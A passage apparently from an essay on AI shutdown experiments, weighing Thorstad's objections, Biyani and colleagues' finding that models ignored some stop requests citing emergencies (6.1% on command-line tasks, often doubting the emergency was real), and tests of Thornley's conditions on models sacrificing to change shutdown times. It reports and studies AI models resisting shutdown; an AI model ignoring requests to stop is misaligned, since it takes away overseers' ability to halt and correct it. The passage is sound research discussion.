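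Thorstad also objects on theoretical grounds that an agent that cares even a little about people's wishes should treat an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on is dangerous. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Biyani and colleagues' results give this limited support. On the command-line tasks, models ignored 6.1% of requests that cited an emergency, one of the highest rates, and ignored requests least often when the task had been cancelled. Models that ignored the emergency usually doubted that it was real, so urgency may help only when the agent believes the person who claims it.

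Thorstad's caution applies to reassuring results as well. If a model's refusal to stop doing maths problems is weak evidence about a catastrophe, so is its willingness to stop. But experiments on weak models can still test steps in an argument. Smith's reply to critics of unrealistic experiments applies here too, because Thornley's conditions don't mention size or intelligence. If a small model chooses shutdown times at random but still gives something up to change them, that is evidence against his step from choosing at random to not making such sacrifices. Thornley can reply that he expected only advanced agents to meet all the conditions. In that case, larger models with the same training should make these sacrifices less often, and repeating the experiment on them would test this.
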